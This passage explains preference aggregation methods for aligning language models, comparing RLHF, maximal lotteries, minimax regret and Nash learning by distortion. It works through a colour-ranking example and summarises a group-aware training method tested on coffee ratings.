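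In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. RLHF favours red, while the maximal lottery always picks blue, which a majority prefers to each of the others. To apply minimax regret, we can score each person's first, second and third choices as 1, 0.5 and 0. Red then has a regret of 0.5 for the majority, and blue has a regret of 1 for the minority. The best mix picks red two thirds of the time and blue one third, which gives everyone a regret of one third. This rule ignores the size of each group, which a majority might reasonably resent.

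*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by average satisfaction. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average that any fixed lottery could achieve to the average under the trained model. When people reliably choose the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, Nash learning has at most about half the distortion of RLHF, and no method can have lower distortion than Nash learning.

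But a model that knows something about its user may not need a lottery. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example in which half of users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second. Any fixed lottery has an average value of 0.5, while a model that can tell the two types of user apart achieves 1. They also developed a training method that uses information about which groups a user belongs to, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.
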